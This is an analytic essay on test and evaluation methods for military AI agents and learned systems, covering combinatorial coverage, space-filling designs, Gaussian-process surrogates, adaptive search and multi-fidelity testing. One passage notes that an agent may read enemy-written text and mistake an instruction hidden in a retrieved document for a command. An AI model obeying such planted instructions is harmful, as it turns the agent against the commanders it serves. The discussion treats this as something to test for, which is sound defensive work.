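In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues ask what such testing could establish. They collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions that agents weaken. Several are statistical: that planners can specify the inputs, that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, and that a result stays valid until someone changes the software. Agents weaken the last assumption because one that accumulates memories can change without a software update.

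Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent chooses which sensors to query. If testers vary the weather, the agent may query different sensors, so the weather changes both its inputs and its results. The researchers conclude that this makes results harder to attribute to the weather. It is harder to tell how the weather affects results, but random assignment still gives a valid estimate of its total effect, including the part that comes from the agent's choice of sensors. Testers would need logs and further experiments to separate that part from the rest.

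Scoring is a more serious difficulty. In another scenario, an agent recommends moving two units. One move is routine, while the other leaves the main force unprotected an hour before it attacks. A tester who categorizes both as "unit reassignment" and checks only one could miss the dangerous move. An agent can also take an unsafe step and still get a good result, so the response variable has to cover the agent's steps as well as the outcome.

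Richard and colleagues' main remedy is a bounded mission envelope. Testers declare a specific role and context for the agent and sample scenarios from that space, as developers of automated cars do with weather, road types and speeds. They raise two objections to their own proposal. The conditions of command and control are much harder to state in advance than those of driving, and an enemy tries to create situations outside the envelope. They also recommend repeated runs with the same software, tools and starting memory, to measure normal variation before looking for changes. They base their argument on documents and about a dozen interviews rather than trials of an agent.

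### Bounded missions and open-ended tasks

There is a good case for using ordinary factors when the mission is narrow. For example, an agent might only propose routes for supply convoys, use a fixed set of data feeds and start each run with an empty memory. Planners can list the number of convoys, road damage, missing reports, enemy activity and available time as factors. Each setting leads to many trajectories, but their average outcome is well defined, and a designed experiment can estimate how this average changes with the factors. Simulation can supply enough runs to average over prompt wordings and random seeds, and to check for abrupt changes between the tested settings.

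An assistant that accepts any request from a commander has no comparable list. A tester can call "type of task" a factor, but its levels have no order or distance that would let the tester infer performance on a strike plan from results on supply plans. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the test, the difficulty of individual items and their interactions with the system accounted for most of the measured variation, and no observable factor explained about a quarter of the variance. Having experts label tasks by difficulty may not help. On a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty that the question writers assigned and the difficulty for the models.

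For such an assistant, testers can sample real requests instead of constructing conditions, so they don't need a list of factors. If it handles 90 of 100 randomly chosen past requests well, its success rate on past requests is about 90 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points. That estimate applies only to past requests, and users will ask for different things once they learn what the assistant can do.

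A bounded envelope is useful only if something enforces it, such as software that rejects requests outside the tested role and blocks untested actions. Even then, the agent may read text written by an enemy. Richard and colleagues point out that a language model can mistake an instruction hidden in a retrieved document for a command. Planners can make hidden instructions a factor in the test, but the factor's levels will include only instructions their own team thought of.

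## Can covering combinations of factors replace estimating their effects?

Ten factors with three levels each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conditions, more than any field trial can run. The designs that DOT&E asked for require fewer runs because they are meant to fit a model with few coefficients. Software testers often use combinatorial testing instead. They choose runs so that every combination of levels within each small set of factors occurs at least once, and then look for failures without estimating effects.

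### Covering every pair

The list of runs is called a covering array. In an array of strength t, every combination of levels of any t factors appears in at least one run, so strength 2 means that every pair of levels of any two factors appears. Ten factors with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of levels, which makes 405 pairs of levels in total. Each run sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs of levels. Nine runs would be enough if no pair of levels repeated, but with three levels that is possible only for up to four factors. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 14 runs as the proven minimum for ten factors.

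The number of runs grows slowly as factors are added. In an example from NIST, five runs cover every pair of levels for four two-level factors. By a formula that Kokkala and colleagues quote, six runs are enough for ten such factors, and ten runs are enough for 126. Good arrays are not always easy to find, and Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* called for better access to them.

An array can cover every pair of factor levels and still give wrong estimates of the factors' effects. The four-run fraction of the sensor test, with angle equal to the product of terrain and light, is a covering array of strength 2 because each pair of levels from any two factors occurs exactly once. If the sensor's software crashed whenever a steep angle coincided with darkness, one of the four runs would trigger the crash. But the same four runs gave the wrong sign for the effect of angle.

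The 14-run array has the same weakness. If the ten factors are unordered categories, a model with only main effects has 21 coefficients, too many to estimate from 14 runs. Each level appears only about five times, so even if the other factors were held fixed, a test at the 5 per cent significance level would have about a 35 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two levels. For this reason, DOT&E's July 2013 memorandum called covering arrays inappropriate in most cases for characterising performance. It recommended combinatorial designs for finding problem cases, mainly in developmental testing and in operational tests of business software.

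### Why the method works for ordinary software

Much of combinatorial testing's appeal comes from Richard Kuhn and colleagues' finding at NIST that software failures usually involve only a few variables. NIST's *Our Research Program* traces this work to a 2001 paper on medical devices, whose software failures involved between one and four interacting variables. In thousands of later failure reports, all or nearly all failures involved at most six variables. Most involved only one or two, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. In 2010 NIST published a guide to the method, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*.

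If no fault in a program needs more than t parameters to trigger it, an array of strength t will trigger every fault. Nobody can know t in advance for a new program, but it is plausibly small because of the way people write code. For example, a navigation program might fail when the altitude is in feet and the GPS signal is missing, because one line handles that case wrongly. It will then fail every time both conditions hold, whatever the other parameters are, so one run with both conditions will reveal the fault if the testers recognise the failure.

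With a learned model, a difficult combination of factors more often raises the failure rate than causes failure every time. Suppose a vision model succeeds 90 per cent of the time in most conditions but 60 per cent of the time in woods at night. If one run of a 14-run array combines woods and night, the model will probably pass it. The chance of at least one failure in the other 13 runs is about 75 per cent, so a failure somewhere in the test is weak evidence of a problem in woods at night. Testers would need six runs in that condition for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. To distinguish a 60 per cent success rate from a 90 per cent one with 80 per cent power, they would need about 32 runs in each of the two conditions being compared.

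The single run in woods at night will also most likely show a vehicle with the familiar camouflage pattern. The testers can then mark "night, wooded" as covered without having tried the vehicles the model fails to recognise.

For deterministic outcomes, DOT&E's memorandum treated the strength of the array as the right measure of a design, rather than statistical power. When outcomes are random, it did not recommend basing an operational test on a search for problem cases, because confounded factors would make it hard to find the cause of a failure or predict performance in other conditions.

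### Measuring gaps in a data set

Researchers at Virginia Tech and NIST have since used the same idea to examine data rather than to choose runs. They ask which combinations a set of training or test images contains. Let Uᵗ be the set of all valid combinations of t factor levels and Dᵗ the set of those that occur in data set D. The t-way coverage of D is

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where the bars mean the number of combinations in a set. A second measure compares two data sets directly. Set-difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) is the share of combinations in a target set T that are missing from a source set S:

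SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|.

A higher SDCC means worse coverage of the target, despite the name. SDCC is zero when every combination in the target also occurs in the source, and one when none does.

Suppose a model is trained on images of open ground by day, woods by day and open ground by night, but will be used only at night, in both terrains. The training set contains three of the four possible pairs, so its 2-way coverage is 0.75. One of the two target pairs, woods at night, is missing from the training set, so SDCC²(T, S) is 0.5. Two of the three training pairs are missing from the target, so SDCC²(S, T) is 0.67. Checking each factor separately would reveal no gap, because the training images include day, night, open ground and woods.

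Adding a single image of woods at night would reduce SDCC²(T, S) to zero, as would adding ten thousand. The early measures record only whether a combination is present, although a learned model also depends on how often it occurs. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge this weakness in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* and mention preliminary work on measures that include frequency.

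### Do the gaps predict errors?

Some of the evidence comes from an experiment with satellite images of aircraft, which Lanus and Freeman describe. A model trained on images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, while a model trained in the north did not lose performance in the south. This is consistent with the difference in coverage, since the northern images contained 10 per cent more of the southern pairs of factor values than the southern images contained of the northern pairs. But this is one comparison between two regions, which may differ in many other ways.

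Cody, Lanus and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with handwritten digits, reported in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotation angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map of 25 squares. They made the map with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. An image counts as uncovered if any of its six pairs of factor levels is absent from the training images. All figures in the table are percentages.

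| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from training images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95 | 4 | 7 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 75 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 27 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 17 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so coverage helped to identify difficult inputs. But when Cody and colleagues counted every image in a region as uncovered if at least one image there was uncovered, the difference shrank, and at 75 and 90 degrees it reversed.

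Coverage did less well as a measure of risk for the whole test set. The obvious measure, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training data, stayed between 5 and 10 per cent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. Most errors also occurred on covered images. At a rotation of 45 degrees, covered images accounted for about three-quarters of the errors, and at 90 degrees the network recognised only 21 per cent of covered images.

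The result also depended on the choice of factors. Without the autoencoder's map, coverage did not correlate with accuracy, because rotating a digit barely changes its loops or its amount of ink. The researchers knew they would rotate the images and added a factor that reflects rotation, but testers in the field may not know which change to prepare for.

The experiment by Cody and colleagues shows that coverage of simple features of the data can be informative. They presented this as a rebuttal of earlier critics, who had argued that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. But those critics had examined coverage of neuron activity inside a network, which the experiment largely does not address.

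### Results that change with the data

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for a more general pattern in six public data sets on subjects such as wine, rice, yeast and breast cancer. They trained three standard classifiers on each, split the test examples into those classified correctly and incorrectly, and calculated what share of the training combinations was missing from each group. They expected more to be missing from the misclassified group, and found a difference in nearly every case, though its size varied greatly between data sets.

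But part of this difference would appear even if errors were random, because the two groups differ in size. If the training data contained 100 equally common combinations and each test example showed one of them, 90 correctly classified examples would miss about 40 of the combinations, while ten misclassified examples would miss about 90. The one case with almost no difference fits this explanation, because the classifier, a decision tree on the yeast data, was right 48 per cent of the time and its two groups were therefore about equally large. The difference also grew with the classifier's accuracy, as it would if group size were the cause.

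Cody and Freeman then tried to reduce the dependence on the data set with metric learning, which transforms the features so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They compared the transformed features with the original ones on each data set for combinations of two, three and four features. The best of three transformations increased the difference between the groups in 10 of the 18 comparisons, did not change it significantly in five and reduced it in three, all on the rice data. They fitted the transformations to all the data, including the labels of the test examples, which would not be available for new inputs in the field.

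Coverage can also help decide which new data to collect. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) gave priority to unlabelled examples with many combinations that the labelled data lacked. They compared this approach with standard methods on six data sets and checked how useful the chosen examples were for training other kinds of model. A standard method that picks the examples on which several models are most uncertain did best most often, in seven comparisons. A mixture of uncertainty and coverage did best in six. Lanus and Freeman also cite an experiment on moving a model to a new setting, in which adding a few images chosen to fill gaps in coverage raised accuracy more than adding the same number at random.

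All of these uses require a choice of features, and a wrong choice gives a misleading coverage figure. Lanus and Freeman describe a way to choose them by experiment. For each combination of features, researchers build a training set without it, train a model from scratch, and test whether the model does worse on images that contain the combination. They keep the size of the training set and all other training conditions the same. On satellite images of aircraft, the image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were correct. Season affected only how many aircraft it found, and the camera's maximum angle from vertical affected neither measure.

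This procedure is a designed experiment on the training data. It estimates effects to decide which combinations are worth covering, so coverage here depends on estimation rather than replacing it. It also requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model many times, and a government tester who has bought a finished model may have neither.

### Covering an operating domain

European aviation regulators want developers to show that they have tested a learned system throughout its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) works through an example using VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the difference in altitude, the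 vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice.

The researchers divided these inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 intervals or values, which gives 55,296,000 combinations. They required at least one test point in every combination, a much stricter standard than covering every pair. To make this feasible, they removed the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed from the count, which left 192,000 combinations. They then excluded cases in which the aircraft were moving apart or too far apart in altitude to collide in the remaining time. This left 76,416.

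Earlier simulations had already produced 1.97 million data points, but these covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6 per cent. The earlier work had not aimed for coverage, but the result shows that a large data set can leave most combinations uncovered. The analysis also listed the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations. Covering only the pairs among the three remaining inputs would take far fewer runs, since 6,000 well-chosen ones would be enough even before any exclusions.

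The largest reduction came from dropping two inputs, not from physical constraints, although Stefani and colleagues describe the exclusions as conservative. Dropping those inputs is justified only for the scenarios they considered, in which the other aircraft flies level, and only if the previous advice does not affect whether the new advice is safe. The test also leaves out aircraft that are moving apart, so it would not reveal a system that tells one of them to turn back towards the other.

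They state that coverage shows only that someone tested a region, not that the system behaved correctly there. They refer to an older model of software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, that part produces a wrong internal state, and the error reaches an output that the tester checks. Covering a combination achieves only the first of these. Coverage also gives rare and common situations the same weight, so testers may spend much of their effort on conditions that hardly ever occur.

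### Predicting the untested combinations

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, object that combinatorial methods aim for diverse inputs and do not predict how combinations affect a model's performance. Their own method measures a model's output under simple combinations and predicts it for more complex ones. They tried it on five tasks, including recognising traffic signs, finding objects in driving scenes and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. In the main experiment, they altered each task's inputs in three ways, such as by changing a picture's brightness, contrast and scale. Each change had six levels, from none to severe, giving 216 combinations.

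They ran the 91 combinations with at most two changes and used the results to train a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees. The forest predicted the tested model's accuracy for the 125 combinations with all three changes. If the changes acted independently, multiplication would be enough to predict that accuracy. A model that keeps 90, 80 and 70 per cent of its answers correct under the three changes separately would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, correct under all three together. The forest can also learn from the two-change results when changes worsen each other's effects.

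Arif and colleagues report an overall prediction error below 7 per cent for combinations of three and four changes, with 60 to 80 per cent fewer evaluations than testing every combination. The error was largest where all three changes were severe, reaching 11 percentage points on one task. Training on the simple combinations also gave better predictions than training on the same number of combinations chosen at random. The assumption behind second-order models therefore held fairly well for artificial changes to an input, because most of the effect of three or four changes could be predicted from the effects of one or two.

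The testing conditions were much more favourable than in a field trial. The researchers applied every combination to the same stored images, up to 12,630 of them, so their measurements had little random error. Field testers have a few runs per condition, and the vehicles, branches and weather differ each time. The method covers only changes that someone has listed and divided into levels, and it will give wrong predictions if three changes together cause a failure that their effects in pairs would not predict. Arif and colleagues recommend spending part of the budget on three-way tests when testers suspect such a case.

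### Gaps and effects

Advocates of combinatorial testing for learned systems mostly do not dispute the objection about power, because they use coverage for another purpose. NIST's project with Virginia Tech, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, aims to measure whether test data adequately cover the conditions a system may encounter. Since its 2013 memorandum, DOT&E has taken an interest in this work. Its staff attended the project's opening workshop in September 2024, and the office helped fund Lanus and Freeman's paper.

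When Shaya left ten of the 40 vehicle types out of the radar training images at 60 degrees, ten of the 80 pairs of type and angle were missing, and the networks mostly failed on exactly those pairs. Unlike a power calculation for the flight test, a coverage calculation would have revealed the missing pairs before any testing, using only the labels of the training images.

But coverage does not measure how much a gap matters. When Shaya trained a network only at 30 degrees and tested it at 45, every pair of type and angle in the test was missing from the training data, so SDCC was 1. SDCC was also 1 when he trained at 15 degrees and tested at 60, but accuracy was 71 per cent in the first case and 22 per cent in the second. Testers can learn that the second gap is much worse only by measuring performance with enough runs to estimate it, as DOT&E asked.

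Testers can often cover combinations of factors and estimate their effects with a modest number of extra runs. For ten three-level factors, a standard balanced design with 27 runs covers every pair of levels from different factors three times and lets analysts estimate all the main effects, although large interactions would distort the estimates. With nine runs at each level and the noise known from earlier trials, the power to detect a difference of one standard deviation between two levels is 56 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent at the 20 per cent significance level that DOT&E often accepts.

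## Which designs cope with more factors and irregular performance?

A standard design with 27 runs can handle ten factors if performance follows a simple pattern. A simulator may have dozens of factors, and performance may bend, level off or drop suddenly between the tested levels. But testers can run a simulator thousands of times. Statisticians have developed methods for such computer experiments since the 1970s, and test engineers now apply them to autonomous vehicles and learned models.

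### Spreading runs over the envelope

Space-filling designs scatter the runs so that they leave no large part of the envelope empty. The best known is the Latin hypercube, which McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced in 1979. Suppose testers can simulate the aircraft sensor five times and want to vary its look-down angle from 10 to 60 degrees and the tree cover from 0 to 100 per cent. They divide each factor's range into five equal intervals and number them 1 to 5. They write the angle intervals in order and the tree-cover intervals next to them in shuffled order, here 2, 4, 1, 5, 3. Each row is a run at the midpoints of its two intervals:

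| Run | Look-down angle | Tree cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15° | 30% |
| 2 | 25° | 70% |
| 3 | 35° | 10% |
| 4 | 45° | 90% |
| 5 | 55° | 50% |

Testers can add a third factor by shuffling another column, so the number of runs does not have to grow with the number of factors. A bad shuffle could, for example, leave both columns in ascending order. All five points would then lie on a diagonal, and the testers could not separate the two factors' effects. Software therefore tries many shuffles and typically keeps the one whose two closest points are farthest apart.

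A Latin hypercube tries a new value of every factor in every run. If tree cover turns out not to matter, the testers still have results at five different angles, enough to show a bend. A factorial with four corners and a centre point also takes five runs but tries only three angles. But a Latin hypercube has fewer runs at the extremes. If the effect of angle is a straight line, the variance of its estimated slope is 2.5 times as large as with the factorial. Space-filling designs therefore suit simulations, in which runs are cheap, better than small and noisy field trials.

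### Screening out factors

With many factors, testers can first look for the few that matter. Suppose a simulator has 64 two-level factors. The testers sort them into eight groups of eight and switch all the factors in a group together, from their easier to their harder levels. A resolution IV design for the eight groups takes 16 runs. If only two groups have an effect, the testers drop the other 48 factors and vary the remaining 16 independently in another 32 runs. The total is 48 runs, compared with 128 for a resolution IV design with all 64 factors.

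The effects of factors in the same group can cancel out, so planners have to know which level of each factor is harder. An engineer can safely say that fog makes detection harder, but may not know whether a neural network does better with short grass or long grass.

Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors*, describe a screening method for simulated tests of an unmanned boat from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The boat has to find a vessel in distress, and the simulation has twelve factors, such as wind speed, wave height, visibility and camera angle. Testing every combination with each factor at two levels would take 4,096 runs. Instead, the researchers start with fractional designs that cover many factors at few levels, then test fewer factors at more levels, and finally scan closely around the conditions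 in which the boat fails.

These designs look only for main effects at the start, so they would discard a factor that helps in some conditions and does equal harm in others. In Li's survey, interactions between two factors that both lacked main effects were very rare, but the survey did not cover learned systems.

### Predicting performance between runs

Once the runs are complete, analysts need a model that can follow a curve of unknown shape. The usual surrogate model for computer experiments is a Gaussian process, which assumes that the results of two runs are more alike the closer their settings are. With every factor scaled from 0 to 1, a common formula for the correlation between the results at settings x and x′ is

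R(x, x′) = exp(−Σⱼ θⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²).

The number θⱼ measures how quickly performance changes with factor j. Suppose that the sensor's identification distance averages 6 km over the envelope, with a standard deviation of 1 km, and that one run at medium brightness (0.5) gives 7 km. If θ for brightness is 5, the correlation between the results at 0.5 and 0.7 is exp(−5 × 0.2²) = 0.82. The prediction at 0.7 is then

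6 + 0.82 × (7 − 6) = 6.82 km,

with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.82²) = 0.57 km. At a brightness of 1.0 the correlation is only 0.29, so the prediction is 6.29 km with a standard deviation of 0.96. Far from any run, the prediction returns to the overall average and the uncertainty to its full size.

With n runs, the same calculation uses all the results at once:

ŷ(x) = μ + rᵀR⁻¹(y − μ), s²(x) = σ²(1 − rᵀR⁻¹r).

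Here y contains the results, r the correlations between the new setting and each run, and R the correlations among the runs. In practice, analysts must also estimate μ, which adds a little to the variance. This version passes through every result, which suits a deterministic simulator. If runs are noisy, analysts add a noise term.

The uncertainty estimate is only as reliable as the assumption about smoothness. If θ were 50 instead of 5, the prediction at 0.7 would be 6.14 km with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the run at 0.5 would provide almost no information about a nearby setting. Analysts estimate θ from the runs. If all the runs happen to fall where performance is flat, the estimate will be too low and the model will understate the uncertainty everywhere else.

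A common rule is to start with about ten runs per factor. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, trace it to two papers from the 1990s and give evidence for it. They usually aimed for an average prediction error below 10 per cent of the output's range. In a model of yeast-cell chemistry with four factors, 40 runs gave an error of 2.8 per cent, and 80 runs halved it. The rule works when the output changes gently or only a few factors matter. When ten runs per factor predict poorly, adding runs improves accuracy only slowly, so Loeppky and colleagues consider a somewhat larger experiment a waste. Harari and colleagues (2018) also describe the rule as valid for relatively uncomplicated surfaces and a moderate number of factors. Very complex models can need between 100 and 10,000 runs per factor if the accuracy goals are strict.

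A low average error also does not rule out narrow failures. Suppose a system with 18 factors fails in a region covering one-thousandth of the envelope. A test with 180 runs spread at random would miss this region 84 per cent of the time. The surrogate would then predict success there with high confidence, because all the nearby runs had succeeded.

### An experiment on training data

In *Do-AIQ* (Lian, Choi and colleagues, 2022), researchers from the consulting firm Deloitte and from Virginia Tech (including Freeman) applied these methods to a learned system that looks for wrongly labelled pictures in training data. Two factors were settings of the algorithm. The others described the data: the share of wrong labels (10 to 50 per cent), the proportions of the ten classes, and which of two public picture collections the data came from.

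The ten proportions must add up to one, which rules out the corner points of an ordinary factorial design. The researchers spread points evenly over the feasible proportions and combined them with a Latin hypercube for the other numerical factors. They tested 2,000 settings five times each, for 10,000 runs.

Detection accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of wrong labels rose. Another factor was the ratio between the weights of two training goals, which is one of the algorithm's settings. On one collection, accuracy was low when this ratio was below 1 and jumped to above 90 per cent when it was higher, a step that a straight line cannot fit. On held-back runs, the Gaussian process predicted the accuracy of a classifier trained on the pictures with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for linear regression. For detection accuracy, the errors were 0.8 and 2.4 points.

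The advantage may be smaller at untried settings. If Lian and colleagues chose the held-back runs at random from all 10,000, the surrogate's training data almost always included another run with exactly the same settings. The study's factors also describe how developers build a model rather than where forces use it, so testers of a finished model cannot vary them.

### Choosing the next run

Testers don't have to fix all the runs in advance. In a sequential test, they fit a surrogate to the first results, use it to choose the next run, and refit it with the new result included. They repeat this until the budget runs out or the answer is precise enough.

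The best next run depends on the goal. Suppose the sensor must identify targets at 5 km or more. The surrogate predicts 5.1 km in one condition, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 7.0 km in another, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A tester who wants an accurate map of distances would choose the second condition, where the prediction is less certain. A tester who wants to find the line between passing and failing would choose the first. Its chance of passing is 58 per cent, while the second condition's is over 99. The entropy of a pass/fail result with probability p,

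H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measures this uncertainty in bits. It is 0.98 for the first condition and 0.05 for the second.

More generally, testers can choose the run that they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. Coons and Huan (2025), in *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain*, describe this expected reduction, called the expected information gain, as the typical criterion in Bayesian experimental design. Most realistic models have no formula for it, so software has to estimate it from many simulated outcomes.

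The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed a sequential search for military test ranges, called the Range Adversarial Planning Tool. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, explain that it looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. For example, moving an obstacle slightly may make a vehicle take another route and run out of battery. The tool fits a Gaussian process and scores each candidate scenario by

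(slope of predicted performance)ᵍ × (uncertainty of the prediction)ᵛ,

where the tester chooses g and v. A high g keeps the search near boundaries it has already found, and a high v sends it to unexplored areas.

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, therefore developed a faster version that uses only the runs nearest to each candidate. It multiplies the variation in those runs' results by the runs' distance from the candidate.

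He compared the adaptive search with a Sobol sequence, another space-filling design, on artificial functions with known boundaries. With two factors, the adaptive search needed 500 runs to cover 90 per cent of the boundaries, and the Sobol sequence needed 1,100. With three factors, the adaptive search needed 12,100 runs and the Sobol sequence 26,200. The adaptive search needed less than half as many runs in both cases, but adding the third factor multiplied the number of runs by about 24 for both methods.

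### Eighteen factors

Mullins then simulated an unmanned underwater vehicle that had to visit three areas in order, surface in a fourth to transmit data within a time window, avoid obstacles and a no-go zone, and return home. The 18 factors included the start time, the time window and the positions of the obstacles. Each mission could succeed or fail on its objectives and on safety, which gave four outcomes and six possible boundaries between them. The Sobol sequence produced 850,000 valid runs and the adaptive search 883,000.

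The adaptive search put at least 50 per cent more of its samples on each of the five rarer boundaries, but on average its runs were only about 10 per cent closer to a boundary. Even 850,000 runs are sparse with 18 factors, which form 262,144 combinations at two levels each and 387 million at three.

Distances also become less informative as the number of factors grows. With two factors scaled from 0 to 1, the distance between two random scenarios averages 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are much closer than others. With 18 factors, it averages 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so most scenarios are about equally far apart, and even a scenario's nearest neighbour may differ from it in important ways. Gaussian processes have the same problem because their correlations depend on distance.

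Mullins reduced the problem by estimating each factor's influence during the search and shrinking the scale of factors with little influence. When he added up to ten irrelevant factors to a three-factor function, the share of runs near a boundary fell by about 90 per cent without this correction and by about 15 per cent with it. The correction works only if few factors matter, the same sparsity assumption that fractional designs rely on.

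### From simulation to the water

In November 2017 the laboratory tested some of the tool's scenarios on a real vehicle at the Navy's range in Keyport, Washington. It had about 123,000 simulated runs to choose from, but time for at most 24 runs on the water. Mullins picked five pairs of scenarios, with the two in each pair on opposite sides of a boundary.

Before the trial, he simulated 2,000 small variations of each chosen scenario. The simulations revealed boundaries that the original search had missed near three of the five pairs. In one case, a slight change in the length of the transmission window determined whether the vehicle completed one, two or three of its survey areas.

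In the water tests, the simulation's tide data had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed also differed. In two pairs of scenarios, the vehicle still behaved as predicted, though bad weather limited one pair to a single run of each scenario. In a third pair, it made the predicted decision but then took a different route. The other two pairs showed the expected contrast only after the team changed the starting battery level or the time window. The variations had prepared the team for such shifts, but searching within the simulator could not have revealed that its tides were wrong.

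The vehicle's software was hand-written, and its decisions depended on quantities such as battery level and distance, which were among the simulated factors or followed from them. For a neural network that reacts to the texture of the ground, the same search would find only failures that the simulator's graphics can produce.

Analysts also cannot use the share of failures in such a search as a failure rate. In the simulations for Keyport, 57 per cent of the missions broke a safety rule, but the adaptive search had chosen 120,000 of the 150,000 planned scenarios by looking for places where outcomes change. The other 30,000 were spread over the possible scenarios without regard to how often the Navy would meet them. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used adaptive importance sampling to search for rare accidents of a driving system with deep-learning components. This method allows analysts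 to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

### Combining cheap and expensive tests

Multi-fidelity testing combines results from several versions of a test that differ in cost and realism. In a March 2024 paper, Seif and colleagues, including Kristen Alexander of DOT&E, used a drone-video detector as an example. They made cheaper versions of the test by blurring the original video, flying a drone with a worse camera, and using scenes from video games.

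The simplest way to combine simulation with live runs is to use the simulation to correct the live average. Suppose testers fly 20 conditions drawn at random from the envelope and measure an average identification distance of 5.8 km. They also simulate those 20 conditions and thousands of others. If the simulated average is 6.4 km for the 20 and 6.0 km overall, the testers drew easy conditions. Subtracting the 0.4 km difference from the live average gives an estimate of 5.4 km. If the simulator is wrong by the same amount everywhere, its error cancels in the subtraction.

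The gain depends on the correlation ρ between live and simulated results. With enough simulated runs and the best size of correction, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.9, 20 live runs combined with simulation give an estimate as precise as about 105 live runs alone would. If ρ is 0.5, the equivalent is only about 27 live runs.

In slides on work that DOT&E funded, Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a method for choosing which version to run next. Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), the report of a project that Freeman led for the office, also has a section on multi-fidelity testing. The procedure in the slides has four steps:

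- List the requirements and give each a probability that the system meets it.
- Choose the simulation that promises a large reduction in entropy for its cost.
- Run it and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
- Stop when the entropy falls below 0.01 bits, which corresponds to more than 99.9 per cent certainty either way.

The researchers tried this on YOLOv8, a neural network that detects objects, in a simulated car at a roundabout. The requirements included working in rain and working with a quarter of the view randomly blocked. They report 41 per cent lower cost. All the tests were simulations, so the result concerns how efficient the search is, not how well the search predicts performance on a road.

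Much depends on the assumed accuracy of each simulation. Suppose a requirement starts with a 50 per cent probability of being met. A cheap simulation gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time and costs one unit, while an expensive one is right 95 per cent of the time and costs ten. They reduce the entropy by 0.12 and 0.71 bits, so the cheap one gives a larger reduction per unit of cost. If its errors were independent, nine passes in a row would raise the probability above 99.9 per cent and end the test. But if the cheap simulation leaves out glare on wet roads, all nine runs share that omission, and the ninth adds hardly any evidence about performance in rain.

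Researchers outside defence have begun to check when a simulator that needs little compute can be trusted. The driving-test method in *SimFusion* (2026) trains a classifier to predict whether such a simulator will agree with a more compute-intensive one on a scenario, and uses the prediction to decide which one to run. In experiments with four simulators, it found more failures than searches with a single simulator or a surrogate model. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) chooses the scenario and the simulator together, based on how much each choice reduces uncertainty relative to the compute it uses. Neither method can detect an omission that all the simulators share.

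For language-model agents, the cheap version can be a smaller model. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes testing whether an agent's behaviour has changed by running many trials on a cheap model and fewer on the expensive one, then combining the two p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. With the standard unweighted formula, 0.01 from the cheap model and 0.5 from the expensive one combine to 0.03, which is significant at the usual 5 per cent level even though the trials on the expensive model, the one people will use, gave no evidence of change. Testers who want to know about that model should estimate the change in it and use the cheap runs only to make that estimate more precise, as with the 20 flights.

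## Can a generative model's internal coordinates serve as test factors?

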